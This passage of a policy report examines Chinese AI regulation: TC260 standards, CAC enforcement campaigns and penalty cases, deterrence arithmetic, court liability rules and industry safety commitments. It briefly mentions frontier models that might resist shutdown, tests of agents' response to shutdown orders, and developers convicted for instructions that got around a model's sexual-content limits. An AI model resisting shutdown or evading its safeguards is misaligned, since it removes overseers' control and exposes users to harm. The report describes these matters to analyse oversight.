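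After launch, the regulator can still penalize a company only for breaching a binding duty. If a chatbot produces forbidden political content, the regulator can use poor test results as evidence that the company did too little to prevent it. But if the company tested only 300 questions instead of the 1,000 the appendix recommends, and nothing went wrong, there may be no violation to punish. CSET's translators had doubts about how enforceable the stricter parts of the standard would be, given the "cutthroat competition" in the industry and how quickly companies replace their models.

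The framework is further from being law. TC260 issued version 3.0, although China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) attributes it to the Chinese government. Wen said regulators could still use it as a yardstick when supervising companies, and that companies following it might win more trust from customers. An official could raise it at a regulatory summons, for example by asking whether a developer had tested its agent's response to a shutdown order, but could not fine the developer just for ignoring the framework.

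TC260's practice guides are also advisory. The committee's January draft describes them as technical documents that explain standards and give practical guidance. Geopolitechs describes the yearly framework as a way for the CAC to keep its influence without issuing new binding rules. This approach lets the CAC respond quickly to new risks, and drafters can describe a danger before anyone has a reliable test for it. The tests with pass marks mostly concern content, so developers can postpone work on loss of control without breaking a standard that officials apply at filing.

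## What the enforcement record shows

TC260's tests matter most before a chatbot launches. After that, a developer's incentive to obey the rules depends on whether officials find violations and how they respond. Officials act often. In 2026, the CAC's local offices dealt with more than 14,000 AI products in about two months. But most penalties the CAC publishes concern content, labels or missing assessments, and it rarely names the company or gives the size of the fine.

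### How a case runs

A case can start with a complaint, an inspection or a report from a platform. For its 2026 campaign, the CAC opened a section for AI problems on its complaints site, according to its July 2026 notice. The Jiangsu office opened its own channel for five kinds of violation, including missing labels and data poisoning (planting bad material in a model's training data). Beijing officials combined regular patrols and software screening with public tips and platforms' self-checks. App stores also look for violations, and Huawei's store added a check on whether generative AI apps have completed their filing and label their content.

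Suppose that a user in Guangdong complains about an image generator that puts no labels on its pictures. The case would probably go through some of these steps:

1. Officials from the local CAC office try the product and may visit the company. Guangdong's office uses software patrols, human review and on-site supervision.
2. They call the company to a regulatory summons and describe the violation.
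3. They order the company to correct it, often with a formal warning.
4. If a law provides for a fine, they may fine the company, the staff responsible, or both.
5. They may have app stores remove the product, or order the company to suspend or close it.

The CAC's September 2026 notice on the campaign lists warnings, fines, removal and closure for AI products whose operators refuse to correct them. A company that cooperates quickly therefore has a good chance of avoiding the worst penalties, but officials can skip the lighter ones. Among ten cases that the CAC published on 15 September 2026, they ordered one small AI service offline but gave another only a warning and an order to correct the problem.

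If officials suspect a crime, they pass that part of the case to the police. They did this with an employee in Beijing who, after a dispute over his contract, had planted malicious code in an app with about 350,000 users. They also fined his employer for failing to notice.

Local CAC offices handle most cases, and the central CAC publishes some of them. The central CAC may also start cases against big companies. In April 2026 it told local regulators to act quickly against three well-known products, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026). A central order may help enforcement where a local government wants its AI companies to grow.

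### What officials publish and what they keep private

The CAC publishes totals for its campaigns and short accounts of "typical cases". Each case in the September batch has a paragraph on what the company did, which laws it broke and what kind of penalty it received. The CAC doesn't name the companies and identifies one only as "a certain technology company" in Sichuan. It also replaces parts of users' account names with asterisks.

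None of the ten cases includes the amount of a fine, and the CAC doesn't publish how many companies it summoned. Some cases do include how long the violation had lasted. One Shanghai company, for example, had ignored a weak password since 2020. The CAC also reports that a second check of a hospital in Henan found the risk still there. The two cases about AI services have no such details. The inspector's opinion of a big developer's safety tests would be the most useful missing document for that developer.

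Eight of the ten cases concerned ordinary network security or personal data, such as weak passwords and a property company that secretly collected customers' facial data. Officials imposed fines in six of those eight. The other two concerned generative AI, and neither ended in a fine. Two cases are too few to show that officials treat AI companies more gently, and losing a service can cost more than a fine. The security and data cases also relied on national laws that have their own fines, while the CAC based the two AI cases on departmental rules.

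Published cases are also slow to show how officials use a rule. *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026), a commentary for companies that handle Chinese data, described the property company's case as the first its writer had seen under the relevant article of the Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect in 2021. Before this case, officials may have applied the article without publicity, or may not have applied it at all.

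### The special campaigns

The CAC has run a special campaign (a time-limited, nationwide enforcement drive) against AI misuse in each of the last two years. The 2025 campaign lasted three months and had two phases. In the first, officials removed illegal AI applications and pushed for better labelling, and in the second they targeted people who used AI to impersonate others or to make rumours and pornography, according to China Daily (2025).

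The CAC announced a four-month campaign on 30 April 2026. MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026) reports that the first phase targeted what the regulator called problems at the source: unfiled models, weak safety review, unsafe training data, data poisoning and poor labelling. The second phase covered false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to children. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) also lists "digital swill", or muddled, low-grade AI content, among the targets. One example in the September notice was a set of AI videos that put characters from the classic novel *Journey to the West* into absurd new plots.

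The 2025 figures below come from MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative*, and the 2026 figures come from the CAC's two notices.

| Phase | Results published | Items removed | Accounts punished | AI products, websites and apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first | 20 June 2025 | 960,000+ | Nearly 3,700 | 3,500+ |
| 2026, first | 6 July 2026 | 6 million+ | 26,000+ | 14,000+ |
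| 2026, second | 2 September 2026 | 5.61 million+ | 49,000+ | 2,400+ |

Some news reports give the 5.61 million items as the total for the whole 2026 campaign. This can't be right if officials counted items the same way in both notices, because they had already removed more than 6 million in the first phase. The September figures probably cover only the second phase. In that case, officials removed more than 11.6 million items and punished more than 75,000 accounts in four months.

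In the first phase of the 2026 campaign, officials dealt with four times as many AI products as in the first phase of the 2025 campaign. It is hard to tell how much of the increase came from stricter enforcement, because people in China also used far more AI. The country had more than 700 million users of generative AI by June 2026, 98 million more than six months earlier, according to China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026).

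The word "product" also needs care, because the first-phase count for 2026 includes agents, many of which are small characters or assistants that users build on a company's platform. Shanghai's regulators had taken down about 2,700 agents by 12 June 2025, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). Eight days later the CAC gave a national total of just over 3,500 AI products. If that total included Shanghai's agents, they made up about three-quarters of it. China has 10,740 companies working on AI models, agents, robots and related products, according to China Daily, so the 14,000 products of 2026 must also include many too small to have a company of their own.

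### Action against users and action against developers

Most of the people officials punish are users who posted something. TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026) reports that in February 2026 regulators announced they had penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items in a drive against unlabelled AI content. By early May, the authorities had removed over 98,000 accounts for the same reason, according to OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents.

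The September notice shows the same priority. Six of its seven groups of examples are about social media accounts, including ones that faked disaster scenes, swapped celebrities' faces into vulgar dances or made cruel cartoons for children. Only the seventh is about AI products. Several agents on four platforms had covers, descriptions or conversations with sexual content or other material harmful to minors.

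Punishing accounts can reduce the amount of fake video online, but it does almost nothing to penalize the developer of the video generator. It may even help the developer, because it places the blame on customers. Under the labeling rule, providers must build labels into their products, and people who upload AI content must declare it. Officials have closed 98,000 accounts and summoned a handful of companies, so they enforce the uploaders' duty far more often than the providers', partly because there are many more uploaders than developers.

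Large platforms can have a conflict of interest when they police AI content. The CAC relies on Douyin, Weibo, Bilibili and others to find and remove this content, and in the second phase they published 46 notices about their own clean-ups. ByteDance owns Douyin and also makes several of the generators whose output Douyin has to check. Reporting missing labels on that output could cost the group money, a risk Douyin doesn't face when it reports a competitor's product.

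Some of the campaign reached developers directly. In the first phase, officials removed more than 1,300 AI goods from sale and took down nine open-source datasets that broke the rules. Zhejiang's office, which covers Hangzhou, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based, checked how well models screened content and how safe their training data were, then had companies fix specific problems. In the second phase, it held "one company, one policy" consultations with the main local platforms. These sound more like advice than punishment. The office hasn't published which companies failed or how badly.

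### The company cases

The best-known case began on 28 April 2026, when the CAC announced that labelling failures in three ByteDance products had violated the Cybersecurity Law, the Interim Measures and the labelling rule. The products were Jianying, a video editor whose international version is CapCut; Maoxiang, where users create and talk to AI characters; and Jimeng AI, a website that generates images and video. China Daily reports that local regulators summoned the operators, ordered them to correct the problem, issued warnings and imposed "strict penalties" on the staff responsible.

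Reuters noted that the regulator gave no details of these penalties. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) presents the case as a step up in enforcement, but no report of it mentions a fine on ByteDance. It was unusual for the CAC to name products from one of the country's largest technology companies. The CAC acted almost eight months after the labelling rule took effect, although anyone could have checked a generated video for the label. Nothing published shows whether ByteDance left labels out to please customers or just built them badly.

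In an earlier round of labelling cases, on 25 November 2025, the CAC announced warnings, orders to correct and removals from app stores for a group of mobile apps, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation. In May 2025, a state cybersecurity centre named 35 apps for collecting more personal data than users had authorised or the service needed. The list included the chatbots of two leading developers, Zhipu's Qingyan and Moonshot AI's Kimi, according to the OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025).

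| Date | Company or product | Violation | Type of shortcut | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Zhipu Qingyan, Kimi and 33 other apps | Excessive collection of personal data | Outside the five types, but extra data has commercial value | Public naming |
| November 2025 | A group of mobile apps | Missing AI labels | Leaving out labels | Warnings, orders to correct, removal from app stores |
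| April 2026 | ByteDance's Jianying, Maoxiang and Jimeng AI | Inadequate AI labels | Leaving out labels | Summons, orders to correct, warnings, penalties for staff |
| September 2026 | Four platforms with partly hidden names | Agents with sexual or harmful content | Weak content checks | Warning, fine, removal or closure for those that refused to correct |
| September 2026 | A Sichuan company's WeChat mini-program | No visible or embedded labels; no safety assessment | Leaving out labels and launching without assessment | Order to take the service offline |
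| September 2026 | A Jiangsu company's two websites | No safety assessment | Launching without assessment | Order to correct, warning, strict measures against staff responsible |

The two September cases from Sichuan and Jiangsu are the closest in this group to a penalty for an unfiled service. The Sichuan company ran a WeChat mini-program that chatted with users and generated images. Its output had no visible labels and no labels embedded in the files, and the program added none when users exported their work. The Jiangsu company ran "API relay" sites, which offer several developers' models through one service. A relay costs little to set up because it needs no model of its own, and its owner may assume that the original developers have done all the safety work. HexCode warns companies against that assumption, but adds that the case doesn't mean every product that calls another company's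 model needs its own assessment.

Neither company had carried out the required assessment, but the regulator closed the Sichuan service and let the Jiangsu company correct its sites. The Sichuan service had also failed to meet labeling requirements, which may explain the harsher penalty, or the two provinces may enforce the rules differently. The two cases therefore give developers little basis for predicting their own penalties.

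Officials have also removed unfiled services in bulk. In the summer of 2023, shortly before the Interim Measures took effect, Apple had to remove more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store. *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, by the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, lists this among the authorities' quick reactions to ChatGPT. Shanghai's regulators made unregistered AI services one of six targets in 2025. These removals affect many small developers at once, with no individual case published for any of them.

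### Weak tests and dangerous models

None of the developers in the table was punished for testing a model too lightly. The Sichuan and Jiangsu cases come closest, but those companies had skipped the assessment altogether. Officials would find it much harder to prove that a developer had tested too lightly if it had filed a complete assessment based on 2,000 easy questions. None of the cases concerns a model that could escape human control or help someone build a weapon or carry out a major cyberattack.

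Officials paid some attention to testing during the 2026 campaign. Weak safety review was one of the first phase's targets, and Zhejiang's office had companies run "high-frequency regression tests", which are tests repeated often to check that old problems haven't returned. This would address one common shortcut, since a developer in a hurry may fix a fault and never check it again. The July notice mentions this work in one sentence and doesn't connect it to any penalty.

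The same notice praises several developers for their precautions. MiniMax blocks people who try to use its AI to write viruses or phishing software. Zhipu checks long conversations for users who start innocently and then change direction. DeepSeek screens the data it collects for hidden attempts to manipulate the model. The praise suggests that regulators now care about cyberattacks as well as forbidden words. But the CAC hasn't published tests of how well these defences work, and companies have an incentive to describe their own precautions favourably.

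Officials may handle serious problems with frontier models in private. A public case about a model that helped hackers would embarrass the company and might show others how to do the same. Outsiders can't tell whether officials are handling problems privately or haven't looked for them.

### Would a penalty deter an early launch?

A simple calculation shows how much work a fine can do. Suppose that a developer cares only about money and can launch a model early by skipping tests. It gains from doing so if

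G > p × (F + L),

where G is the gain from launching early, p is the chance that officials catch and punish the company, F is the fine and L is whatever else it loses, such as sales during a suspension.

Zhipu can supply the scale. Its revenue was 954 million yuan in the first half of 2026, or about 5.3 million yuan a day. Assume that skipping tests brings a launch forward by 30 days, that the new model raises sales by 10%, and that Zhipu keeps half of the extra revenue after paying for computing. These assumptions are invented for the example, and there is no suggestion that Zhipu has done this. The gain would be

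G = 30 × 5.27 million × 0.10 × 0.5 ≈ 7.9 million yuan.

The maximum fine under the revised Cybersecurity Law is 10 million yuan (see also Mills, 2026, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*). If L is zero, the early launch is profitable unless the chance of punishment is above 7.9 ÷ 10, or 79%. The actual deterrent is weaker, because the maximum is for exceptionally severe consequences. A company that merely refused to correct a network-security problem would be fined at most 500,000 yuan, so the early launch would be profitable even if officials were certain to catch the company.

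Losing access to app stores for 60 days would cost Zhipu at most about 43 million yuan. About 825 million yuan of its half-year revenue came from cloud services, which business customers don't buy through a phone's app store. The remaining 129 million yuan comes to about 0.71 million a day, and probably not all of it depends on apps. An order that stopped all of Zhipu's services for 60 days would cost about 316 million yuan.

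| Penalty | Cost to the company (million yuan) | Chance of punishment above which early launch stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for refusing to correct | 0.5 | None; it always pays |
| Maximum fine | 10 | 79% |
| Maximum fine and 60 days out of app stores | 53 | 15% |
| Maximum fine and 60 days with no services | 326 | 2.4% |

A credible threat to suspend a company's services deters far better than any fine in the law. The threat to remove an app from app stores is strongest against companies that depend on consumer apps, such as the owner of a companion chatbot, and much weaker against developers that sell most of their AI to other businesses. Removal also doesn't delete the app from phones that already have it, so a popular chatbot could keep many of its users for a while.

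The chance of punishment matters just as much, and it is probably lowest for weak testing, because officials can't check the records of thousands of companies or test all their models thoroughly. If that chance were 5%, even the maximum fine plus 60 days out of the app stores would have an expected cost of 2.6 million yuan, a third of the gain.

Investors can matter more to a company than sales or fines. In July 2026, Zhipu sold new shares for about HK$31.4 billion, according to Merits & Tree. The price was HK$1,588 a share, 13% below the previous day's close. If bad news had lowered that price by another 1%, Zhipu would have received HK$314 million less, more than 25 times the maximum fine. A public penalty just before a share sale would be a serious threat. But a company can also gain by rushing out an impressive model before the sale, provided nobody discovers that it skipped tests.

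The example leaves out penalties on individual managers. A fine too small to matter to a company may still matter to a person who has to pay it, and officials penalised staff in both the ByteDance and Jiangsu cases. The personal penalty may deter a product manager more than the corporate one if they expect to lose a bonus for missing a launch date but could lose their career after a summons. It is impossible to say how often this happens, because the CAC doesn't publish what it does to individual employees.

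### Is enforcement lenient on purpose?

Angela Zhang argues that China's authorities have chosen to go easy on AI companies. In early 2024 she wrote that recent AI rules offered "little protective value to the Chinese public". In her view, the rules served mainly to signal support for the industry and to coordinate ministries, local governments and companies around growth. This approach could give Chinese firms a short-term advantage over American and European ones, but regulators might fall behind the technology until an accident or even a disaster happened.

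Zhang's explanation starts with the state's interests. The government makes AI policy, but it also invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it is not strongly committed to strict regulation. American chip controls make it even more reluctant to burden its own firms. Zhang adds that harms such as job losses and invasions of privacy had not yet become serious threats to social and political stability. This implies that officials would be much stricter about any use of AI that did seem to threaten stability.

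Much of the later record fits her argument. The sanctions on ByteDance look mild for a company of its size, and the CAC gave it a chance to correct the problem. Few of the published AI cases involved fines. State investors have since bought stakes in DeepSeek, which gives the government another reason to want the industry to do well.

The opposing view is that fines are a poor measure of enforcement, because officials mostly regulate AI before launch and through informal pressure. In September and October 2026 alone, local offices registered 224 AI products, on top of the national filings, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China. A list of penalties doesn't include the work a company does to answer officials' questions and change its model. Zhang herself describes the assessment before launch as a licensing requirement, and wrote that no other country had one for generative AI.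 The Carnegie Endowment considers the 2023 rules and the standards that followed "still highly burdensome", even after officials softened them.

Officials can also get results without opening a formal case. 羊城派's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026) reports that during the second phase of the 2026 campaign, they urged Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Baidu's Ernie Bot to check themselves for content harmful to minors and block it better. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) adds that these services tightened their review of training data and output. In early 2023, the authorities told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms, and Zhang's account mentions no penalty. The large platforms also closed their companion features in the summer of 2026 around the date a new rule took effect, with no published punishment beforehand.

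Companies have good reason to take a quiet request from a regulator seriously. Between 2020 and 2022, Chinese authorities fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices, stopped Ant Group's share offering at the last minute and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi right after it listed in New York. None of these cases was about AI safety, but an AI developer's managers will remember them when they receive such a request, especially if their company is about to sell shares. In 2018, the authorities temporarily removed ByteDance's news app Toutiao from app stores over inappropriate content. ByteDance blamed its recommendation algorithm, and officials required the company to add human oversight and bring its content into line with socialist values.

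The opposing view is persuasive about content, where counting fines would badly underestimate the pressure on developers. Developers know they could lose far more than 10 million yuan if they ignored the regulator on forbidden political speech or sexual material involving children.

The enforcement record is much less persuasive about dangerous abilities. The self-checks of 2026 concerned harmful content for minors. The filing tests measure what a chatbot writes, and none of the published cases is about an agent that disobeyed its operators. Informal pressure can make companies comply, but there is little sign that officials have asked them to test thoroughly for loss of control or help with weapons. As Zhang's argument predicts, officials are strict where AI touches political stability and leave more room where strictness would mainly slow down their own companies.

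Her conclusion may need updating, because she wrote during the looser part of the cycle that the Carnegie Endowment describes, when the economy was weak and Chinese leaders felt the country was behind. They are more confident now, which favors stricter enforcement, but they still worry about growth, which favors leniency. Officials had already removed apps in 2023 and run a national campaign in 2025, so Mills overstates the change in describing 2026 as the year the CAC moved from making policy to "active enforcement". But by naming three ByteDance products, officials showed that a leading company could no longer count on a private warning.

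## What the courts hold developers liable for

People harmed by an AI service can sue the company without waiting for the CAC to act. A court can award them compensation, whereas an administrative fine goes to the state. Chinese courts had sometimes reached different results in similar AI cases, so on 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court, the country's highest court, issued 24 articles of guidance, *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026), or Opinion. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the Opinion guides judges in applying existing laws, mainly the Civil Code, and creates no new law. In practice, it carries a lot of authority.

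The judges were more direct about commercial motives than China's political leaders have been. Jiang Peishan (2026) reports in the courts' own newspaper (*技术不是“免责牌”*) that the committee of senior judges reviewing the draft wanted courts to curb AI developers' "profit impulse" (获利冲动) and make them take more responsibility for safety. But the top court also wants the industry to grow. Its president had told the national legislature in March that judges allow technological innovation a "margin for error" (Dang 2026, *China’s top court says it treats AI cases with care*).

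### When a company is at fault

Under Article 3 of the Opinion, a company normally has to pay only if it was at fault. The person suing must prove that they suffered harm, that the company's conduct caused it, and that the company was careless or acted deliberately. Chinese law also has presumed fault, where the company must prove that it was careful, and strict liability, where care is no defence. Courts may use these only where a law provides for them.

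To decide whether a company was at fault, judges consider how risky the use was, how independently the system acted, what the company did to prevent harm, and what was technically possible. They also consider how far the user could foresee and control the harm.

In a hypothetical case, a company runs a chatbot that answers patients' questions about medicines. Its engineers know that the model sometimes confuses milligrams with micrograms, and that checking each answer against the official public list of doses would catch most of these errors. The check would cost 30,000 yuan, but the company skips it to launch before a holiday. A patient takes too much of a drug and pays 80,000 yuan in hospital bills. She has a good case, because the danger was serious, the company knew about it and the remedy was cheap. If the company had run the check and the list had contained a misprint, she would probably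 lose, though she could still win under strict liability.

In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered a company to pay 10,000 yuan because its website generated pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, without the rights holder's permission. The court found the company at fault partly because it had no proper way for people to complain, did not warn users about infringement and did not label its pictures. All three precautions were cheap, and the Interim Measures already required a complaints channel and labels.

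Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University, interviewed in China Daily's *Legal guidelines 'seat belt' for artificial intelligence use* (2026), defends the fault rule, arguing that heavier liability could discourage innovation. Fang Jianzhong, in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”* (2026), supports the Opinion but thinks the standard for finding fault is still hard to apply. Judges could use TC260's standards to decide what a careful developer would have done. The standards would help most in cases about forbidden or offensive content, because they have few tests for anything else.

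### What a complaint obliges a provider to do

Article 7 covers chatbots that invent damaging claims about people. If a chatbot falsely tells users that a teacher was convicted of theft, she must first send the provider her real identity and some initial evidence that the claim is false. The provider must then promptly take the necessary measures, such as stopping the chatbot from repeating the claim, or it is liable for the harm. A user who deliberately tricks the chatbot into making the claim is also liable.

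A provider that acts promptly does not have to pay compensation, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Supreme People's Court Issues First Rules for AI Adjudication* (2026). Si Yanli, a senior official at the court, argued that providers cannot foresee what users will type or review every answer. This is a fair argument about a single false sentence concerning one teacher, but a weaker one about a type of error that the provider could have found by testing. If a company only has to respond to complaints, it has less reason to look for problems before launch, and the first victims go uncompensated.

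Under Article 1197 of the Civil Code, an online service shares liability if it knew or should have known that a user was harming someone through it and did nothing, even if nobody complained. The Opinion has no article on this, but Jiang reports that the senior judges did not rule out using Article 1197 against AI companies. A developer whose own tests had revealed the problem would be at the greatest risk of liability. As with the Cybersecurity Law's duty to report defects, a developer that had tested less could more easily claim ignorance, unless the court decided that it should have known.

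The notice rule also comes from cases about websites, where a company can delete a post. A chatbot may repeat the same accusation in different words, and the Opinion does not specify how reliably the provider must prevent this.

### Prices and cars

The Opinion treats other kinds of harm differently:

| Situation | Who may have to pay | What the person suing must show |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot invents a damaging claim | The provider | The provider received a proper notice and did not act promptly |
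| An algorithm charges customers different prices for the same product | The business | The difference was unreasonable and caused harm |
| A defect in an automated car causes a crash | The maker or seller | The defect, the harm and the link between them |
| A defect and a driver's mistake together cause a crash in a car with driver assistance | The driver and the maker or seller | Both contributed to the harm |

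The price rule does not ban all personalised prices. A discount for new customers might be reasonable, for example, and the Opinion leaves that judgement to the courts. *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (Liu Yan, 2026) reports that consumers can also claim punitive damages from sellers who defraud them with AI imitations of celebrities.

Carmakers face stricter liability than chatbot companies because a car is a product. If a defect causes a crash, the maker can be liable even if it was careful. Judges deciding whether an AI product is defective consider its purpose, its ability to learn by itself and how much control the user had. Sun Haoliang (2026), in *规则转译*, attributes the difference in liability to the fact that cars can directly injure people, while generative AI mainly produces information. This reasoning is less convincing for AI agents, which can make payments and delete files.

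Most automated cars on sale in China only assist a human driver. *“临危甩锅”成历史* (Liu Xi, 2026) describes crashes in which the system switched itself off a second before impact and left the driver legally responsible. Under the Opinion, a driver's mistake no longer excuses a maker whose defective car contributed to the crash. According to *读懂最高法新规* (An Ranran, 2026), the driver and maker each pay according to their share of the blame, or equally if the court cannot determine the shares. Judges can also order the maker to hand over complete driving records. The maker pays only if the car was defective, so Shen overstates the rule in saying that the driver, maker and seller will share liability.

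The legislature is also considering a draft road traffic law, which it first reviewed in August 2026. The draft would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations committed while a car was driving itself. Drivers would remain responsible in cars that only assist them.

### The voice, the campus and the companion

The Beijing Internet Court decided China's first case on AI voice cloning in April 2024. A media company had hired a voice actor to record audiobooks and owned the copyright in the recordings. It gave some of them to a software company, which used them to build a text-to-speech product. The actor later found her voice in videos she had not recorded. The court held that copyright in a recording does not include the right to clone the speaker's voice, and that the actor's rights in her voice covered the AI version because listeners could still recognise her.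 The media company and the software company had to pay her 250,000 yuan. Companies that had only resold or used the product did not have to pay damages, because the court did not find them at fault.

The two companies could have avoided the dispute by asking the actor for permission. The Opinion now applies the same principle nationwide, and Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) presents the Beijing judgment as an earlier example.

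A chatbot company won the best-known case on false output. In June 2025, a user asked a chatbot about university admissions, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it insisted that it was right and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. When he showed it the university's information, the chatbot admitted the mistake and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He did, asking for 9,999 yuan.

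The court dismissed his claim in January 2026. It held that an AI has no legal personality and so cannot make a binding promise, and that the chatbot's promise did not count as the company's either. The court treated the chatbot as a service, so the user had to prove fault. But the company had clearly warned users that answers could be wrong, and had used technical methods to make them more accurate. The user also could not show that he had lost anything. Neither side appealed, according to Liang, so the judgment is final.

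This was a sensible result for a harmless mistake. The court considered what the company had done to reduce errors as well as its warning, so a warning alone might not have been enough. Another developer might still conclude that it can save money by displaying a prominent warning instead of improving accuracy. In another case, a court held a provider liable after its AI generated a false criminal accusation.

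In September 2025, a district court in Shanghai convicted two developers of AlienChat, a companion app, of producing obscene material for profit. One received four years in prison and the other 18 months. The app had about 24,000 paying users and had earned more than 3 million yuan. The court found that the developers had written instructions for the underlying language model that got around its limits on sexual content.

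The developers argued that they only wanted to make the characters more lifelike, that users had led the conversations, and that the conversations were private. They appealed, and the hearing in January 2026 ended without a verdict. Merits & Tree list it as the second stage of China's first prison case against an AI provider over pornographic content.

The first judgment shows that developers can go to prison for what their model writes, at least if they profit from it and deliberately weaken its safeguards. How widely this applies depends on how courts define "deliberately". If a developer could be guilty just because users coaxed sexual content out of its model, almost every chatbot company would be at risk. The conviction is easier to defend if the developers removed the limits because they knew sexual content would sell.

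Producing obscene material for profit is a crime in China even if no user complains, but leaving out a test for dangerous abilities is not a crime in itself. Prosecutors could bring another charge against an online service that refuses a regulator's order to fix its security, but only if serious consequences follow. The Opinion also tells judges to punish deliberate crimes firmly and to be cautious about innovative conduct in AI research.

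### Suing a company that holds the evidence

The person suing usually cannot see the company's test results, training data or internal messages. In the medicine example, the patient would need to prove that the engineers knew about the mistake, and the best evidence would be on their computers.

The Opinion gives plaintiffs some help. If a company withholds relevant documents or data without a good reason, the judge can accept the plaintiff's claim that the material would hurt the company's case, according to *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (Cheng Zijiao, 2026). The rules for copyright cases are stronger. Once the owner shows that the AI produced something very similar to the original work, a developer that denies infringement must provide evidence about its training data and how the model works.

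But a judge cannot order a company to produce the results of a test it never ran. A missing test can itself suggest carelessness, if the patient can show that a careful company would have run it. She would probably need an expert to show that, and few people would pay for one to recover 80,000 yuan.

The sums are small for a large developer. The 250,000 yuan in the voice case is a little more than Zhipu earned in an average hour in the first half of 2026. Xu Wei (2025), in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, argues that damages for violations of personality rights, such as reputation and privacy, should stay low because providers are usually only negligent and few people see what a chatbot writes in one conversation. He would usually not award damages for emotional distress, but would have providers send corrections to the users who saw the false claim. Corrections would help a victim's reputation but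 would do little to make companies test more.

Suppose the missing dose check injures ten patients, who each lose 80,000 yuan. The total harm is 800,000 yuan, while the check would have cost 30,000 yuan. But if the company expects only one victim in 50 to sue and win, it expects to pay only 800,000 ÷ 50 = 16,000 yuan, so it profits by skipping the check. The check is the less expensive option only if more than 3.75% of victims recover their losses. Lawsuits are even less likely to deter unreasonable price differences, since few customers will go to court over 20 yuan.

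The Civil Code allows punitive damages when a company knowingly sells a defective product that kills someone or seriously damages their health. A carmaker that ignored a known defect would face a much larger financial risk than a chatbot company, as long as courts treat chatbots as services rather than products.

Public bodies can sue on behalf of many people. The Consumer Protection Law gives this power to the China Consumers Association and its provincial counterparts. Prosecutors can sue over mass violations of consumers' rights or personal data, and over harm to children. None of these laws excludes AI, so a consumer association could challenge unfair prices that would never justify a private lawsuit, and prosecutors could sue a companion app that illegally collected children's conversations. These bodies have more resources than an individual, but they are part of the state or close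 to it, so they may hesitate to sue a company the government wants to succeed.

### Harm that has not happened yet

Most lawsuits start after someone has suffered a loss, but Chinese law allows some earlier action. Under Article 8 of the Opinion, a person whose face appears in fake sexual videos can ask for an injunction before the damage becomes irreparable. The court can order the user to stop and the AI provider to help. Under a 2016 judicial interpretation, consumer bodies can also sue over goods or services that endanger people's safety, even if nobody has been hurt yet.

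Public-interest suits of this kind could in principle reach a chatbot with a known, dangerous fault. They are much less suited to a frontier model that might help someone build a weapon or resist shutdown. A judge would need evidence of a definite danger, which may not exist if the developer has not run the tests. If the company uses the model only internally, there are no consumers to protect.

Under the Opinion, courts can excuse developers who share code modules free of charge and publicly describe their functions and safety risks. The exemption protects volunteers who could not afford a lawsuit. It is unclear whether the exemption also covers a large company that publishes a model's weights, and Fang lists its limits among the points that need more work. If such companies are covered, they could reduce their liability by publishing a list of risks, which costs less than fixing them.

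Compensation for the worst accidents would come too late, and the company could not pay it. Zhipu's revenue, for example, is a tiny fraction of what a pandemic would cost. A developer can lose no more than it owns, so even the certainty of losing in court would not make it weigh the full cost of a disaster that large.

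## What Chinese companies have promised and disclosed

Precautions against the largest dangers depend partly on what developers do voluntarily. Chinese companies signed joint safety commitments in 2024 and 2026. Since August 2026, several leading developers have delayed or limited the release of models they considered dangerous. Most evidence about these steps comes from the companies themselves.

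### The industry commitments

In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed the AI Safety Commitments of the AIIA, the industry alliance tied to CAICT. They made six promises:

- to set up a safety team and a system for managing risks;
- to test their models for safety, including by having people deliberately attack them;
- to protect training data and users' data;
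- to secure the software and hardware that the models run on;
- to be more open about what their models can and cannot do;
- to do research on the safety of frontier AI.

The Chinese companies' promises closely mirror those that developers from several countries made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, according to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025). The Chinese promises set no minimum number of staff or tests, so a company could keep them with only three safety engineers.

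Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025), a law firm update, records that 18 companies disclosed in mid-2025 what they had done under the commitments. Seventeen had signed at first. The companies described their own work and chose what to include. Such reports are fairly good evidence that a safety team exists, because employees would know if it didn't, but much weaker evidence that the team can stop a launch. Companies are also unlikely to list the tests they skipped.

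The China AI Safety and Development Association repeated the commitments in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and frontier risks. Elmgren and colleagues pointed out that DeepSeek was missing from this second round and that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though compliance was patchy in other countries too. A commenter on their article called it "highly misleading", saying that companies had not yet signed the second document because it was a plan for future work, and that DeepSeek had just reported on the first commitments. If that is right, DeepSeek's absence means little, but the commenter did not address the criticism about Seoul.

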